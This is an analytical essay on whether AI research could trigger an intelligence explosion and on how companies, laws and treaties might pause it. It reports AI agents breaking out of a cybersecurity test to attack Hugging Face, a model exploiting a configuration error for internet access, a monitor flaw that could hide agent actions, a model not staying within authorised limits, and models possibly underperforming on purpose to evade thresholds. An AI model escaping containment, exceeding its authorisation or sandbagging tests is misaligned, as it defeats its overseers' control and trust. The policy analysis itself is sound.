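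Which estimate is right depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and a large supply of artificial researchers could plan experiments better, catch bugs before a run starts and stop each run as soon as the result is clear. But methods that work in small models often fail in large ones. Efficiency gains also don't increase the number of frontier experiments if the company uses them to make its frontier models larger.

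Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. Inputs in other parts of the economy often can't easily replace one another, and Epoch thinks this is evidence about AI research. But it is risky to apply an elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes to a million-fold increase in labour. For example, an economist might model a company that has today's staff but whose only computer is a person with an abacus. If she gave staff and computing power equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, she would conclude that unlimited computing power could only double the company's progress, which is absurd.

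### Tasks that only people can do

Artificial researchers may also be unable to do some of the work. Tadepalli calculates the most research that a company could do if it had unlimited AI labour but still needed people for some tasks:

R<sub>max</sub> = L / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

Here L is what the human researchers could do alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity between different research tasks. The table gives R<sub>max</sub> as a multiple of L:

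| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

With an elasticity of zero, more work on one task cannot make up for too little on another, and the limits are the same as under Amdahl's law. The limits are much higher at 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, because a company can partly make up for scarce human judgement by doing much more of everything else. For example, it might test a hundred ideas instead of asking its best scientist to choose one. At that elasticity, a tenfold increase in research requires AI to be able to do about 59 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90 per cent at zero.

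These figures are upper limits that a company reaches only with unlimited AI labour. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the computing power needed to run it has to fall quickly enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the human tasks limit progress, and if it only takes over more tasks, the company has to spread the same computing power across more of them.

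In Tadepalli's main estimates, the returns to research are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both have to exceed 1 for AI research on AI to sustain itself. When Tadepalli varied the assumptions across the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. That share depends on which ranges of assumptions the simulations include, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the simulations. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of about ten, and measuring that rate better would reduce the uncertainty more than measuring all the other inputs better together.

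The estimate for taking over tasks is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its METR time horizon, even though a model fails half the time on tasks of that length. It also takes its spread of task lengths from METR's tests, which are tidier than most research. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The calculation also leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges could be one of the largest bottlenecks. But it may underestimate the effect of an AI with better judgement than any human scientist, because it treats that judgement only as a gain in efficiency.

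### The time each generation takes

Even when *r* is above 1, the loop can't run faster than companies can build each new system. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the "generation time". In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how much each generation improves.

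He thinks it is very unlikely to shrink that far. An AI agent might redesign the software around it in seconds, but such redesigns soon stop helping if the underlying model stays the same. A new way to pre-train models may take months, and a new technology for making chips may take decades. Forethought replies that a company can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency improves 30-fold, for example, the company could train a system with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time, cutting a two-month training run to 20 days.

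Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum at some point. If each generation still improves by the same proportion, growth will then be fast and exponential until it eventually levels off. Even with a minimum of one month, software that doubled in efficiency each generation would become about 4,000 times more efficient in a year.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the effect of full automation with computing power held constant. It concludes that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as the recent pace, and potentially more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works. It describes its exact numbers as "obviously not to be trusted". Progress at ten times the recent pace would fit ten years of progress into one, but that doesn't establish how much more capable than a person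 the resulting system would be.

### What AI companies have measured

The most direct evidence comes from inside AI companies, and most of it is self-reported. Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". According to Tadepalli, the index divides the work into 378 categories and weights each by the staff time it takes. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude's share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings of individual tasks.

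If AI could do exactly 26 per cent of the tasks, Tadepalli's formula implies that research could reach at most about 2.2 times what people could do alone, even with unlimited AI labour. At an elasticity of zero, the limit would be 1.35 times. The true limit could be lower, because Claude still needs supervision on the work it leads, or higher, because AI speeds up some of the work it doesn't lead. The growth in the index matters more than its level, because the limit would rise to between 10 and 370 times if the share reached 90 per cent.

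Gains on single tasks can be much larger than gains in overall productivity. Anthropic has reported a 52-fold gain on a task that involves training code, but a gain that large on work that takes up 5 per cent of a researcher's time makes her only about 5 per cent more productive overall. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. That finding deserves some weight, since Anthropic has better data than outsiders and a commercial reason to advertise an acceleration.

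Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though scores on many public benchmarks have risen quickly. If he is right, some of the skills that benchmarks measure are not what currently limits research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for AI research on AI to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capabilities, has to make that research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. Over a ten-point rise, gains of 9 per cent a point would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 for gains of 15 per cent. On this estimate, AI is speeding up research on AI, but progress would slow down if computing power and the number of human researchers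 stopped growing.

The 9 per cent figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge the effect. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain from each point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

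They add that the loop could accelerate without making AI much better at most other things, because it needs only the skills used in AI research. A system can practise many of those skills on problems with reliable scores, such as making a program run faster. An AI could become ten times better than its engineers at optimising training code and still be no better than a person at running a school.

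## Laws, pauses and accidents that could halt development

Even if AI research by AI systems could sustain itself, people might choose to stop it. A company can halt its own training run, a government can forbid one, and several governments together can restrict the chips that large runs need. Stopping a run takes only minutes, but it is much harder to maintain the stop while competitors continue.

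### What companies have promised

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" ability in an area such as cyberattacks. A model with "Critical" ability also needs safeguards during development, so only a Critical rating can delay training. OpenAI decides the rating itself and can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

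In its original 2023 framework, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it could change this pledge without anyone's permission. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have Critical cyber ability as reasons for slowing down in August. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI is rewriting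 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 per cent. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched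 every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now has to pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before its public release. The series has continued, and Zvi has already reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra.

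On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pre-training its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This latest delay did not follow a particular incident. It will last at least six weeks, or longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Over 100 more employees have moved to safety and security work, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports.

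These pauses show that companies will accept some delay for safety, but each was short and each company decided for itself when to resume. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks. A delay of that length postpones a more capable model but does not make it less likely that someone will build it.

### Which laws could block a model

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk, and to fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. But the Act doesn't cover research before a model goes on sale, so an American company could lose its European customers and still use the model at home to develop the next one.

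California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It does not let officials forbid a release. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure every 15 minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

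The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agrees to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the whole system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. The accord also sets no level of ability at which training must stop.

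The accord might still have some legal effect. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that hasn't signed. That could matter if someone sued a developer after an accident. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

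Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments. He wants a law that lets authorities block the training or release of models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their abilities. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

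The waiting period would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If each generation doubled the efficiency of AI software, a 90-day wait would allow at most four doublings a year, for a 16-fold gain, and a 60-day wait would allow six, for a 64-fold gain. A 14-day wait would allow 26, for a gain of about 67 million-fold, so training time would probably limit progress much more than the wait would. Developers might also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable.

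Critics worry that rules like Amodei's would protect established companies from competition. President Trump also opposes Amodei's proposals. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States would not allow "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

### Defining what to ban

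A law against superintelligence has to define which systems it covers. It can't ban anything more than ten times as able as a human, because there is no agreed zero point from which to measure ability. A US executive order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. A ban on "Super Intelligence" would therefore cover ordinary AI such as spam filters. The order asked for a proposed definition by late November, though only Congress can change the law.

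Training compute is the easiest threshold to apply, because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law covers models above 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to train an equally capable model. Genewein and colleagues cite efficiency gains of three- to sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take between 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> in two years, at or below California's threshold. A developer can also stay under a threshold by training a smaller model and giving it more compute at test time.

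Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a system that shares our goals could escape our control if it far outstripped our understanding, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve.

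Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

One problem is that perplexity depends on how developers split text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 2,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their average losses per token are 2 and 1.6, so their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.0. Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character, but they would still need to agree on a text that no model had seen in training.

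A more serious problem is that a model can become much more able while its perplexity barely changes. In the earlier example of a model that learns to choose the right method for a mathematics problem, perplexity would fall from about 7.39 to 7.36. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't show how much more able a system is than people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models.

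Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what a regulator cares about, but the results depend on who runs them and how. For example, if the law had set a limit of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have scored below it with standard software and above it with OpenAI's memory features. A developer could also keep a model below the limit by training it to do badly on the tested skills, or a model might deliberately underperform. Even if neither happens, tests miss skills that nobody thought to include.

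Some thresholds are based on how much AI speeds up AI research. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, one sign of a Critical ability is that, for several months, new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make as much progress before the sign appeared as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace. A company that held steady at four times the 2024 pace would never reach this threshold, however capable its models became.

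The speed-up is also hard to measure. Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. After reviewing the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, WPXI reports. The two findings are about different things, but if a law set a threshold at twice the normal pace, someone would have to decide which one counts.

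For its first limit, OpenAI suggests requiring developers to show that they can still monitor the model, because monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. This requirement directly tests one of the safeguards and doesn't need a scale for measuring ability. However, it wouldn't ban superintelligence, because a developer could build a system far above human level if it showed that its monitors worked.

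### Treaties and how to check them

Some campaigners want a complete ban. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The following month, researchers at MIRI proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and restrict research into more efficient training. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a registered, monitored facility.

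The table shows why these limits are so low. It gives the time that different numbers of H100s would need for two sizes of training run, if they worked at 40 per cent of their maximum speed:

| Chips | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs well over 100 megawatts of power, but a thousand chips could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors can therefore enforce a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> by watching large data centres, but to enforce a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, they need to know where nearly all the chips are.

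Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole run, and inspectors could repeat short parts of it to check that the log matched the saved records. They would only need to check a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The method doesn't work for unregistered chips, and it needs hardware security that governments would trust even if the chips' owner wanted to cheat.

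Limits on training compute also weaken over time unless research stops too. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match one of today's 10<sup>26</sup> runs in a little over four years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it would take about two and a half years. A ban on large experiments would probably slow these gains, but ideas are much harder to monitor than data centres.

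Amodei proposes building AI more slowly, with companies coordinating first and countries later. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose large benefits. Slowing down gives researchers more time to improve safeguards, but it prevents a system far above human level only if someone is willing to stop development when the safeguards are inadequate.

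Talks between the United States and China have not yet produced any limit on training. In September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover how to test models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in November, Bessent said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. He added that this wouldn't affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's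 access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad.

### Whether competition defeats restraint

Two developers can end up racing even if both would rather stop together. If each would most like to continue while the other stops, and would least like to stop alone, then each is better off continuing whatever the other does. OpenAI has complained about a version of this problem, saying that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other companies had comparable standards.

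The argument is weaker when developers can see and respond to what others are doing. If one company resumes and its competitor notices within a week, the first gains at most a week's advantage. Inspections and embedded evaluators could therefore make a joint pause easier to keep, even if they couldn't force anyone to join.

A developer that pauses alone can wait for roughly as long as its lead before competitors catch up. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The pauses of 2026, which lasted weeks, fit this pattern. A law that stopped every US company might hold for six months or a year before China caught up, but a longer halt would need China's agreement. Competition is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against an agreement that covers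 every developer near the frontier.

Investors may also be more tolerant of delays than the argument suggests. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day the company announced its six-week delay. Other news may have caused the rise, but the delay didn't make the price collapse.

An international halt is more feasible for AI than for most software because the most advanced AI chips depend on factories run by TSMC in Taiwan and on machines made by the Dutch company ASML. A few governments could therefore cut off new supplies without the consent of every developer. That would slow growth but not stop training on the millions of chips already in use. Restricting supply also encourages countries to make their own chips. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it wants to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

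A serious AI accident could change what governments are willing to do. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months and the rest by 2023. Japan had shut down all its reactors by late 2013 but began restarting some in 2015. China stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half. Of the three, only Germany stopped permanently, and it had a large anti-nuclear movement long before 2011.

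The attack on Hugging Face led to pauses lasting weeks and more calls for regulation, but not to a binding limit on training. An accident that killed many people would put far more pressure on governments, especially if investigators could trace it to a particular model. It could also make the race worse, because if a foreign AI system caused the damage, a government might decide it needed a stronger one of its own. Bessent already argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for US companies to stay ahead.
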